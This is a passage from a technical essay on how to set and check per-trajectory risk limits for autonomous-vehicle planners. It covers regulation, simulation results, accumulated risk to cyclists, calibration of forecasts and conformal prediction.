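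Another way to choose the limit is to ask people what risk they would accept. In a survey of 499 people, half rated stated levels of fatal risk for human-driven cars and half for self-driving cars. Respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. But half of them accepted self-driving cars only at a risk about 350 times lower than the current worldwide rate of 17.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year, or roughly one death a year per two million people. Together, these results imply that the respondents would also reject the risk of human driving, which most people accept whenever they get into a car. It is therefore doubtful that such ratings measure what people would tolerate in practice.

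Geisslinger points out that nobody can get a cyclist's prior consent ten times a second, and suggests that people might instead consent to the parameters that guide the planner. A survey on the limit would have to present the risk in a form that people can judge, such as the yearly risk to someone who cycles to work, because few people have a view on whether 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸ is the right limit over two seconds.

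### What the law requires in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this.

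Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month", while the secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP that he expected January 2027. If he is right, the rules are not yet in force as of October 2026.

The manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable safety risk. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the central principle of the January draft is that the system must meet this requirement and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This helps with choosing a benchmark because it excludes drunk and reckless drivers, but it doesn't give a crash rate for the rest.

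The omission is deliberate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, rather than on a single performance metric. A guidance document on the evidence that manufacturers should provide was still in draft in the spring. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, lists it for the working party's September session.

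The UK uses nearly the same words in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This standard also covers the vehicle's driving as a whole and gives no figure for an individual plan.

The European Union comes closest to setting a number. Its Regulation 2022/1426 leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, but an annex gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value. At five serious injuries per death, this is 5 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per two-second window. Like the human record, the indicative value is an average for a whole system, not a limit on one trajectory.

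"Absence of unreasonable risk" is also the usual aim of safety cases in the industry, including Waymo's. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the phrase to ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. An engineer using these definitions still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

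ISO 26262 sorts hazards by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it, and then prescribes measures for each grade. It could omit how much risk may remain because a human was driving. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Management Core* that the driver of a car with an assistance system can overrule it, so the driver's own abilities served as a stand-in for accepted risk. For an AV without a driver, they find neither a specified level of reasonable risk nor a common understanding of how to reach one, and they leave society to negotiate the level.

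*The Quantitative Risk Norm*, by Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, proposes a way to connect such a level with engineering. The norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as serious injury, and divides it among types of incident. Suppose the norm allows 10⁻⁷ serious injuries to cyclists per hour of driving, and the AV passes five cyclists an hour. The average pass can then carry a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. This figure doesn't limit the risk of the worst pass, but engineers can use it to test a proposed R_max. If a simulated fleet with that R_max exceeds the norm, R_max is too high.

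A regulator that did prescribe a number for each trajectory would also have to prescribe the measure of risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares several trajectories under different measures, including "value at risk". At a level of 0.999, this measure excludes the worst 0.1 per cent of outcomes, so a trajectory with a collision probability below 1 in 1,000 has a risk of zero and meets even a limit of zero. At a higher level, the same collision can count in full, and the AV may have to choose another trajectory. The TUM measure, probability times harm, counts every collision, however unlikely, so a limit written for one measure can't be used for the other.

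For now, developers have to choose R_max themselves. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that developers also have to decide how to balance safety, efficiency and ethics in general.

### Lowering the limit in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger tested how the limit's value affects driving in an illustrative scenario where an AV approaches a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming truck traffic. Without a limit, the planner selects an overtaking trajectory because following the scooter would keep the AV far below its target speed, and the cost function allows more risk the further the speed falls below the target. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, which he chose only to make the difference visible, and the same settings otherwise, the planner rejects the overtaking trajectories and the AV stays behind the scooter.

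He then ran the 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios with no limit and with four values of R_max. He did this for a baseline planner without a risk term in its cost function, and for the ethical planner with the weights from his survey.

| R_max | Average risk, baseline planner | Average risk, ethical planner | Total harm, ethical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.83 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.21 |
| 10⁻³ | 8.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.38 × 10⁻⁵ | 14.13 |
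| 10⁻⁴ | 7.13 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.62 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.32 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.73 |

For the ethical planner, a limit of 10⁻⁵ reduced average risk by about 36 per cent and total harm by 21 per cent, or about three fewer expected serious injuries in 2,000 scenarios. Harm fell with each of the first three reductions in the limit, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single comparison. The limit hardly changed how the harm was divided among the AV's occupants, pedestrians and cyclists, and other road users.

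The baseline planner did worse with a limit of 10⁻⁵ than with 10⁻⁴. Risks above 10⁻⁵ fell from 4 to 3 per cent of planning steps, but very high risks became more common and the average risk rose. This is probably due to the fallback used when no candidate meets the limit. The ethical planner then chooses by risk alone, but the baseline planner has no risk term to choose by. A low limit is therefore of little use without a good rule for when the planner can't meet it.

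Those cases dominate the results at the lowest limits. With R_max at 10⁻⁶, the ethical planner's average risk was about 25 times the limit, so some of its plans must have far exceeded it. The fallback would matter less in ordinary traffic.

The AV's average speed was slightly higher at a limit of 10⁻⁶ (8.75 m/s) than at 10⁻³ (8.68 m/s), although a lower limit would be expected to slow it down. Geisslinger attributes this, and the rise in harm between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, to the simulated traffic, which doesn't brake for an AV that slows down or stops. The experiment therefore shows that a limit can reduce risk in critical situations, but not how much travel time a strict limit adds. Harm was lowest at 10⁻⁵, but this isn't a recommendation for real roads, where the driver behind usually brakes and the best limit could be considerably lower.

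### Many small risks to the same person

A limit of 10⁻⁵ per plan would also be far too high if AVs regularly reached it. If someone cycles to work 250 days a year and 50 AVs pass them each day, that makes 12,500 passes a year. At a risk of 10⁻⁵ per pass, the expected number of serious injuries to the cyclist is 0.125 a year, or one in eight years. At 10⁻⁶, it is one in 80 years. To keep the cyclist's yearly risk from passing AVs at 1 in 10,000, the average risk per pass must stay below 8 × 10⁻⁹. Even if every AV kept to the 10⁻⁵ limit on every plan, their combined risk to the cyclist could still be too high.

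Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025), a preview of a vehicle safety conference, notes that a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour looks very small to a single user of a driver assistance system but has serious implications for a whole fleet. If a million cars each use the system for 300 hours a year, the expected toll is 0.3 deaths a year, or 4.5 over fifteen years. The preview proposes a stricter target of effectively no incidents in the fleet.

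Philosophers know this as a problem for any moral theory with a probability threshold. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith ask what a theory that absolutely forbids killing an innocent person should permit when nobody is sure who is innocent. A natural answer is to permit an act if its probability of killing an innocent is below some threshold. Two acts can then each fall just below the threshold while the probability that at least one of them kills an innocent is above it, so the theory permits each act but forbids doing both.

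The planner has the same difficulty. With a limit of 0.001, it may pass a cyclist, stop at a traffic light, and then pass the same cyclist again, each time at a risk of 0.0008. If it treated the two passes as one manoeuvre, the risk would be about 0.0016, which exceeds the limit. Whether the AV may drive this way therefore depends on where the engineer divides the drive into plans, a choice that seems morally irrelevant. R_max is also meaningful only with its planning period.

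In a reply to Jackson and Smith, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008) argue that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. They reason that the constraint protects individuals, not a total, so two acts that endanger two different people needn't be added together. This view suits a planner with a limit for each road user and answers a large part of the objection, since over an hour the AV's risk falls mostly on different people. It doesn't answer the objection in the commuter's case, because all 12,500 passes endanger the same person.

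A budget for each trip would cap the sum of the risks across all its windows. But the AV would treat people it meets late in the trip differently from those it meets early, for reasons unrelated to them, and an operator could renew the budget by splitting one trip into two. A budget for each person fits the objection better, but AVs would have to recognise the same cyclist from day to day and share that information with other AVs, which few cyclists would want.

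A budget for each encounter needs no extra tracking, because the AV already monitors the cyclist's position while the two are near each other. This budget can change which option looks best. Staying behind (option C) exposes the cyclist to a risk of 0.00008 in each two-second window, which adds up to 0.0016 after 40 seconds. A wide pass has a risk of 0.0008 per window and takes about three seconds, so it counts as two windows at most and adds no more than 0.0016. A planner that compares only the next two seconds will always rate C as safer for the cyclist, even though following closely for several minutes is worse than one careful pass. The AV could avoid both close following and passing by falling further back.

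Running budgets of any kind can forbid a plan because of earlier risks that led to no collision, which is odd. Once the AV has passed the cyclist safely, a second pass at 0.0008 still exposes the cyclist to a risk of only 0.0008. The accumulated risk matters when someone decides in advance how AVs should drive, so it seems better to use the budget at the design stage, by setting the yearly risk that a person may face from all AVs, estimating how many encounters that person has, and deriving a limit for each plan. The developer can later check the fleet's logged risks against the budget.

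Such a budget can also reflect Hansson's condition that an imposed risk must be part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed to it. One would set the budget by asking how much yearly risk from AVs is fair to the commuter, given the benefits AVs bring them, for instance by replacing more dangerous drivers. One would then derive the limit for a single plan from that budget.

### A stricter limit for people outside the car

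Hansson's condition also raises the question of whether everyone should have the same limit, because the AV's occupants chose the trip and benefit from it, while the cyclist neither chose it nor benefits from it.

Safety regulators in other fields make this distinction. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), puts the limit of tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. With the same factor of ten, a planner could allow 0.001 for the AV's occupants and 0.0001 for everyone else, and only C would then meet the limits when the AV is behind the cyclist.

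The difference matters more when the AV must put someone at risk. Suppose one trajectory puts a risk of 0.0008 on the occupants and another puts 0.0005 on a pedestrian, with no other risks. Under a single limit of 0.001, both pass, and a planner that minimises total risk chooses the second. Under the two limits, the second fails, so the occupants bear the risk of their own trip and the total risk is 0.0003 higher. The EU's rule doesn't prevent this, because it forbids only ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside.

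A single limit is simpler to explain and easier for passengers to accept, but it protects a cyclist less than the AV's occupants. The TUM planner counts every possible collision for the occupants, while for the cyclist it counts only a collision with the AV. The cyclist may face a similar risk from the next five cars.

But it isn't always clear who gains from a trip. A child in the back seat didn't choose it, and bus passengers may gain from an AV that keeps traffic moving. An oncoming driver gains nothing from the trip but puts similar risks on others by driving. Reciprocity therefore supports an equal limit for people in other cars, though not for pedestrians or for cyclists who don't drive. The case for a stricter limit is good for those two groups and weak for other motorists.

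Two limits also require a more careful fallback, because trajectories will exceed the stricter one more often. If the planner gave up the occupants' limit first, it might expose them to a risk of 0.05 to spare a pedestrian a risk of 0.0002. It would do better to compare the ratio of each person's risk to their limit, which here is 50 for the occupants and 2 for the pedestrian.

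## What a limit guarantees when the probability estimates are wrong

A planner can only compare the limit with an estimate of the risk, so a trajectory that passes may still put more risk on the cyclist than the limit allows. Two conditions have to hold before the true risk is certain to stay within R_max. At least one candidate trajectory has to pass, because otherwise the planner uses its fallback. And the estimate for the chosen trajectory must not be too low:

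R_true(u) ≤ R_est(u) ≤ R_max

The left-hand inequality holds if the estimates of collision probability and harm are each correct or too high. It can also hold if one estimate is too low and the other is too high by at least the same factor, but an engineer can hardly rely on the errors cancelling out.

"True risk" here means how often the trajectory would seriously injure the cyclist if the AV drove it many times in situations that look the same to its sensors. Suppose one in a hundred such cyclists is about to turn left and has a 10 per cent chance of serious injury, while the others are in almost no danger. The true risk is then 0.001 for all of them, including the one who turns. The guarantee therefore applies to the average risk across people the AV cannot tell apart.

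The TUM planner would not fully meet the second condition even with a perfect forecast, because it counts only the worst moment of each trajectory and leaves out errors in locating people. Forecast errors matter more, though, and even a small one can make the limit useless.

### A forecast that is too narrow

Suppose the AV passes 1 metre from the cyclist's predicted path. The forecast gives a sideways standard deviation of 0.3 metres, but the true one is 0.5 metres. The planner treats the cyclist as a point and calculates a collision probability of about 0.0004, the chance that the cyclist moves more than 3.3 standard deviations towards the AV. With the true standard deviation, 1 metre is 2 standard deviations and the probability is 0.023, more than fifty times as high. If the harm is 0.25, the planner records a risk of 0.0001, a tenth of the 0.001 limit, when the true risk is 0.0057, nearly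 six times the limit.

The planner may also use up the apparent margin by passing closer. At a harm of 0.25, the limit allows a collision probability of 0.004, so a planner that relies on the forecast's 0.3-metre spread can pass at 0.8 metres. With the true spread, it would need 1.33 metres to meet the limit. At 0.8 metres, the true risk is about 0.014, fourteen times the limit.

Stricter limits are more sensitive to this error because they depend on events further out in the tail. At a gap of 1.5 metres, the narrow forecast gives a collision probability of 0.0000003, while the true figure is 0.00135, about 4,700 times as high. Lowering R_max helps the cyclist by making the AV keep a greater distance, but it also makes the stated risk less informative.

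### How engineers test the probabilities

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the example in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), about 80 per cent of the predictions that a model makes with a probability of 80 per cent should be correct. Testers sort predictions into bins by stated probability, then compare the stated probability in each bin with how often the predictions were correct. The expected calibration error, one of the measures in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025), is the average gap between these two values, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

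Calibration error is poorly suited to a risk limit. If a planner always estimates the collision probability at 0.0004 when the true frequency is 0.023, its calibration error is only 0.0226. That would look acceptable in most papers, even though the estimates are too low by a factor of more than fifty. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none), has the same weakness. In this example, the planner's score is only 2 per cent worse than if it had estimated the probability correctly.

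Log loss is more useful. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the planner gave to the outcome that occurred, so it heavily penalises a collision to which the planner gave a probability near zero. In the example, log loss is 65 per cent higher than it should be. It still helps to examine the trajectories with the lowest estimated risks separately, because those are the ones that the limit allows.

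Engineers can test a forecast that takes the form of a two-dimensional normal distribution by checking how often the true position falls near the expected one. If the forecast is right, the true position lies within one standard deviation of the expected position, measured by the Mahalanobis distance, in 39 per cent of cases, within two in 86 per cent and within three in 99 per cent. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) applied this test to several neural networks that predict where pedestrians will walk over the next 4.8 seconds, using recordings from four public places.

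For Social-LSTM, a widely used network, about 54, 79 and 89 per cent of true positions fell within one, two and three standard deviations of the forecast, averaged over the four datasets. Its forecasts were too wide near the centre and too narrow further out. Pedestrians ended up beyond three standard deviations about 11 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. Checking only the centre would have made the network look too cautious, but a planner using its forecasts with a strict limit would have badly underestimated the risk.

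Developers trained this network by minimising the average of −ln f, the same loss that the TUM group uses for Wale-Net. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues blame the loss, arguing that a network can reduce it by improving the expected positions while neglecting the spread. Their criticism is a little too strong, because the loss reaches its minimum at the correct spread if the errors are normally distributed and there are enough data. Neither condition is assured with small datasets and people who sometimes stop or turn abruptly. Their results don't show how well calibrated Wale-Net is, but they are a good reason to test it before relying on the tails of its predicted distributions.

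They also trained the networks with a new loss that directly compares the distribution of Mahalanobis distances with the theoretical one. For Social-LSTM, this raised the share within three standard deviations from 89 to about 94 per cent, so the forecast was still too narrow at the edge. For a newer network, DSTIGCN, they measured the average gap between stated and observed shares over 100 confidence levels. With the usual loss, the gap was 0.109 when the training and test data came from the same place and 0.196 when the test location was new to the network. The new loss reduced these figures to 0.056 and 0.152. Calibration was worse in a new place with either loss, and a car that enters a new city faces the same problem.

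It is less clear how much driving improves when calibration does. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues placed a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians and tested each network trained with the old loss and then with the new one. With the new loss, the collision rate fell in ten of the sixteen comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in one. The largest reduction was from 29 to 15 per cent. The robot also often took longer routes with the new loss, so some of the benefit may come from keeping further away from people in general.

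### When more uncertainty makes the robot bolder

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) show in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* that widening every forecast, the obvious precaution, can fail. They simulated a small robot driving through a corridor 6 metres wide and 40 metres long, with pedestrians walking along and across it. They made the robot's uncertainty about the pedestrians and about its own position too small or too large, then compared its predicted collision risk for the next time step with what happened. The table gives the results for the densest of their three scenes.

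| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Average stated risk | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too small | too small | 0.09% | 4.82% | 88% |
| too small | too large | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47% |
| too large | too small | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95% |
| too large | too large | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67% |

Overstating only the uncertainty about pedestrians made the robot slow but fairly reliable. When the uncertainty about its own position was overstated as well, the estimated risk halved, the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 m/s, and far fewer runs succeeded. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which a very wide forecast spreads the pedestrian's probability over so much floor that little of it falls where the robot will be. The TUM collision probability can also fall as the forecast widens, for the same reason.

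The stated risk was lower than the collision frequency in every row, even where both uncertainties were too large. Part of this gap probably comes from different definitions of a collision rather than from calibration. The planner's formula, as published, includes only people inside a square that extends 0.4 metres from the robot's centre in each direction, while the experiment treats any distance below 0.8 metres as a collision. Comparing the rows is therefore more informative than the size of the gap in any one row.

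Measurements from simulated road traffic show a different pattern, with predicted risks too high in the middle of the range. Li, Que and colleagues (2026) check a learned planner's candidate trajectories against predicted collision risks in *CoSel*, a University of Georgia project unrelated to EthicAR. To test the predictions, they took 5,962 moments from 22 simulated routes, generated 15 hypothetical constant-speed trajectories for each, and compared the predicted risk with how often the trajectories hit someone. With detections from the AV and from roadside sensors, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed frequency of 0.24, and 0.75 to 0.57.

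At the bottom of the range, the risk estimates were too low. When the program used only the AV's own detections, 7.1 per cent of the trajectories it rated as zero risk hit another road user. Adding roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9 per cent. Even when the program used the true future paths of the detected road users, which no forecast could improve on, 1.8 per cent of the zero-risk trajectories still hit someone, probably because the sensors had missed that person entirely.

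These figures overstate the danger of driving, because the imagined AV never brakes or steers during the four seconds. But they show that a low risk estimate can be wrong even when average calibration looks good. The average error over all trajectories was only about 0.073.

A lower limit can remove only the risk that the estimates include. CoSel limits the stated risk to 0.3 for the whole scene, not for each person. In a replay of 8,338 decisions, lowering this limit to 0.1 reduced the share of unsafe choices only from 7.77 to 7.25 per cent and doubled the share of decisions that the program flagged in scenarios without danger.

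On 85 simulated routes, the AV had 31 collisions with other road users. In 27 of them, the learned planner's choice had exceeded the limit at some point in the last three seconds, so the program had already intervened but did not prevent the crash. In the other four, the estimated risk never exceeded 0.24, and in three of those the AV drove into a pedestrian. The AV did not cause all 27 collisions, since in many of the 31 the other party ran into it from behind or while it was standing still. But the 27 show that recognising a risk is of little use if no good alternative remains.

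### Underestimated trajectories pass more often

So far the planner has checked one trajectory at a time. When it filters many candidates, it keeps those with low probability estimates, including some whose estimates are low only by mistake.

Suppose the AV has 25 candidates, each with a true risk of 0.002 to the cyclist, twice the limit of 0.001. The estimates are right on average on a logarithmic scale, and about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of two of the truth. Each candidate then has a 16 per cent chance of an estimate at or below the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 25 passes is

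1 − 0.84²⁵ ≈ 0.99

The planner will almost always find a trajectory that appears acceptable, although none is. The lowest estimate will typically be around 0.0005, so the chosen trajectory may appear to be well below the limit.

If acceptable candidates are also available, the planner is less likely to choose an unacceptable one, but it still can. With 20 candidates at a true risk of 0.002 and 5 at 0.0005, about 3 of the 20 and 4 of the 5 pass on average. The planner then chooses among those that pass partly by progress, and riskier trajectories are often faster.

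Errors in real planners are not independent. All 25 candidates use the same forecast, and if it places the cyclist too far to the right, it lowers the risk estimate for every candidate that overtakes on the left. If the candidates share the error completely, they all meet the limit or all fail it, and the chance that at least one meets it is 16 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for independent errors. If they share half the variance, the chance is about 69 per cent. Correlation therefore reduces the effect considerably in a single round of planning. But the planner replans ten times a second, and if the shared error changes between rounds, one round that underestimates the risk may be enough to start an overtaking manoeuvre that is hard to break off.

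Random sampling adds its own error. Some planners estimate collision probability by drawing possible futures and counting how many end in a collision. With 100 draws and a true probability of 0.002, the count is zero 82 per cent of the time. *Provably Safe Trajectory Optimization in the Presence of Uncertain Convex Obstacles* (2020) found that an optimiser using sampled risks often significantly underestimated the true risk, because sampling could not measure low probabilities accurately. *RAP* (2022) reports the same problem for a planner with few samples, which followed its desired path too closely at the expense of safety. RAP trains the predictor to produce dangerous futures more often, so that a few samples are enough to include some.

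A simpler precaution is to estimate the chosen trajectory's risk again with new samples. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), which presents a method for planning robot motion, did this in a test that ran the planner 100,000 times and checked each trajectory against 10,000 obstacle positions the planner had not used. New samples remove the bias that comes from choosing a trajectory because it happened to look safe in the first samples, but they don't correct a mistaken forecast, because they come from the same forecast.

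### Rare events and the evidence for them

Engineers could avoid much of this argument if they could simply count how often accepted trajectories injure someone. At low rates the counting takes too long. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no event in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. To support a rate below p at 95 per cent confidence after a clean record, this probability must be at most 0.05 when the rate equals p, which gives

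N ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95% confidence that an event's rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a single event. If one event occurs, it takes about 4.7 million trials.

The strength of the evidence from a clean record depends on whether each plan or each pass counts as a trial. A planner makes 3 million plans in about 83 hours, but an AV that passes five cyclists an hour meets only around 400 in that time. A clean record over 400 passes supports a rate below about 0.7 per cent, which is far from one in a million. Counting 3 million passes would take 600,000 hours. A large company could do that in two months with a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day, but the result would be only the average rate over those passes. The company would need separate counts for night driving, for children or for a new city, and a significant change to the software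 would cast doubt on the old data.

Simulation is faster, but its results depend on how accurately the simulator imitates cyclists. It is risky to test forecasts only at ordinary confidence levels, where data are plentiful, and assume that the tails follow the same curve. In the pedestrian measurements, the same network was too cautious at ordinary confidence levels and too confident in the tails.

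The safety standard UL 4600 distinguishes an estimate from the evidence for it. Salem and colleagues quote the standard, which calls for both probability and confidence over the "entire causal chain" that leads to an incident. For the cyclist, that chain includes detection, classification, the forecast and the AV's own control, so a confidence figure for the forecast alone would not be enough.

### Chance constraints and the cost of adding up

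A chance constraint requires the probability of an unwanted event to stay below a stated value. For example, it might require that the AV have at most a 0.001 probability of hitting anyone during the next two seconds. A limit on each person's risk is similar, but it also accounts for harm and applies to each person separately.

To check such a constraint, a planner has to combine the probabilities for different road users and different moments. CoSel treats the road users as independent. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) does the same for the steps of a plan. A safer rule is the sum bound, also called Boole's inequality:

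P(any collision) ≤ Σ p(i, t), summed over all road users i and all moments t

This holds however the collisions depend on each other. If two tend to happen together, the sum counts the overlap twice and is too high, but it is never too low. To limit each person's risk, the planner first multiplies each probability by the corresponding harm. It then adds these products over time for the cyclist, and over both time and road users for the AV's occupants.

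The sum bound corrects the error of counting only the worst moment, but it can be very cautious. Staying behind the cyclist has a risk of 0.00008 at its worst moment. If the risk is about the same at all twenty moments, the sum is 0.0016, so even this option fails a limit of 0.001 and the planner may have to use its fallback. An engineer who introduces the sum bound therefore has to replace an R_max chosen for the worst moment.

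The sum bound also does not correct a wrong forecast. With five road users and twenty moments, splitting a total of 0.001 evenly limits each term to 0.00001. Under the narrow forecast of 0.3 metres, a gap of 1.28 metres would meet that limit, but the true probability at that gap is about 0.005, five hundred times the limit. Passing at 1.28 metres is still much safer than passing at 0.8 metres.

Many researchers have found the opposite error, in which planners are too cautious. Serfling and colleagues note several studies in which planners with chance constraints collided much less often than the constraint allowed. Such caution slows a robot and can make it freeze in a crowd. Nobody has shown that it occurs in the same situations as overconfident forecasts, so it can't be assumed to offset them.

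### Conformal prediction and its average coverage

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shape of the forecast errors. In the version that Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, take as their starting point, engineers collect N recorded paths that they did not use to train the predictor. For each, they measure the largest distance between the predicted and the true position at any moment. They sort these distances and pick the one in position

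k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 paths and α = 0.01, this is the 991st smallest. The planner draws a tube with that radius around each new prediction and keeps out of it. A new pedestrian's path then stays inside the tube with a probability of at least 99 per cent, whether or not the errors are normally distributed. Since leaving the tube does not have to lead to a collision, the collision probability is usually lower than α.

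The method is still limited by the shortage of data on rare events. It needs at least 1/α − 1 recorded paths to support a failure rate of α, or 999,999 paths for α = 0.000001. With fewer, the distance required by the formula isn't in the data, and the radius becomes infinite.

The 99 per cent is also an average over everyone the AV meets. Suppose nine in ten cyclists ride straight on and stay inside the tube 99.9 per cent of the time, while the remaining tenth are about to turn and stay inside only 91 per cent of the time. The overall figure is still 99 per cent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect each road user, because the people with the least protection may be those who behave unusually for a good reason. Separate tubes for different groups help if the AV can recognise the groups in advance and has enough data on each.

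Coverage can apply to each moment separately or to the whole path. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) targets a stated coverage at each prediction time. If each of twenty moments has 99 per cent coverage, the sum bound guarantees only 80 per cent coverage for the whole path. The version above covers the whole path because it uses the largest distance across all moments.

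Its central assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new path could just as well have been one of the recorded ones. The AV's own influence can break this assumption. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car, where the pedestrian's behaviour is of little use for predicting what happens when the car accelerates. If the recorded pedestrians walked in front of cautious cars and the tube is small as a result, the planner can drive closer and faster. Pedestrians then react differently, and the old tube no longer fits their paths.

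The proposed repair works in rounds. The car starts with a tube wide enough to be safe, for example 2 metres, and records how pedestrians react. It then calculates a new radius and changes its driving a little, adding a margin for how much the change could affect people's paths. This assumes that a safe starting radius is known and that a small change in the car's driving can move a pedestrian's path only by a limited amount.

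I would expect the limit on reactions to be the weak point.

 

A pedestrian's decision to cross often has a threshold, so a slightly slower car can lead the pedestrian to walk instead of wait, which changes their path by metres. A very large bound on reactions can account for this, but it makes the margin so wide that the car gains little from the new data.

The repair also takes a lot of data, because it has to hold for the particular recordings used, not just on average over possible recordings. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore reduce the permitted failure rate by √(ln(1/δ)/2N), where N is the number of recorded runs and δ is the chance that the recordings are misleading. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, the reduction is 3.9 percentage points, so the method cannot guarantee a failure rate below that. A rate of 0.001 would take about 1.5 million runs in each round. They tested the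 method in simulation, with a car and a pedestrian and with a quadcopter.

Other conformal planners have had similar success with changed conditions, and they have similar limits. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also recalibrates in rounds as other road users react to the planner. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, its success rate was up to 9.6 per cent better than that of other conformal methods. *When Environments Shift* (2026) widens the tubes to allow for the difference between deployment conditions and those that a generative model produces. It reports that the tubes kept their guaranteed coverage under several kinds of change in ORCA, a crowd simulator. Both results are encouraging, but simulated people follow fixed rules, and real pedestrians may change their behaviour in ways that those rules leave out.

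### Replacing probabilities with assumptions about behaviour

A planner can also work without collision probabilities by keeping the AV out of other road users' reachable sets, the areas they could physically reach in a given time. The TUM planner uses these sets only to assign responsibility. A cyclist who can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² covers a gap of 1 metre in one second and 1.9 metres in about 1.4 seconds. If the AV is still beside the cyclist after 1.4 seconds, a reachable-set check rejects the wide pass as well as the close one.

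The AV can overtake only if it considers a narrower set of movements, based on the cyclist's expected behaviour. An engineer might assume that cyclists stay within half a metre of their line. Both passes then meet the check, but the guarantee does not cover a cyclist who swerves further to avoid a pothole.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into formulas. For an AV following another road user, the minimum safe distance is

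d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the AV and v_f is the speed of the road user in front. The formula assumes that the AV may accelerate at a rate of up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the road user in front brakes no harder than b_max. If the AV keeps this distance and these assumptions hold, it will not run into the road user in front.

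Suppose the AV follows the cyclist at 10 m/s while the cyclist rides at 5 m/s. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 6 m/s², the safe distance is 18.3 metres. But a cyclist who falls may stop far more abruptly than braking allows. If they stop at once, the last term becomes zero and the AV needs 20.4 metres. An AV that correctly calculated the RSS distance and kept exactly to it would then hit them.

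An inspector can read the assumptions in RSS and dispute them one by one, which is hardly possible with the spread that a neural network predicts. RSS also doesn't become less safe when a forecast is too narrow, though it still depends on detecting the cyclist and measuring their speed correctly. Geisslinger objects that rules based on responsibility often neglect the risks that remain when other people behave unpredictably, and cites early findings that an AV relying on such rules alone might put avoiding blame above preventing accidents. In the example of the fallen cyclist, an AV could lower the risk by staying a few metres further away, but RSS would not require it to.

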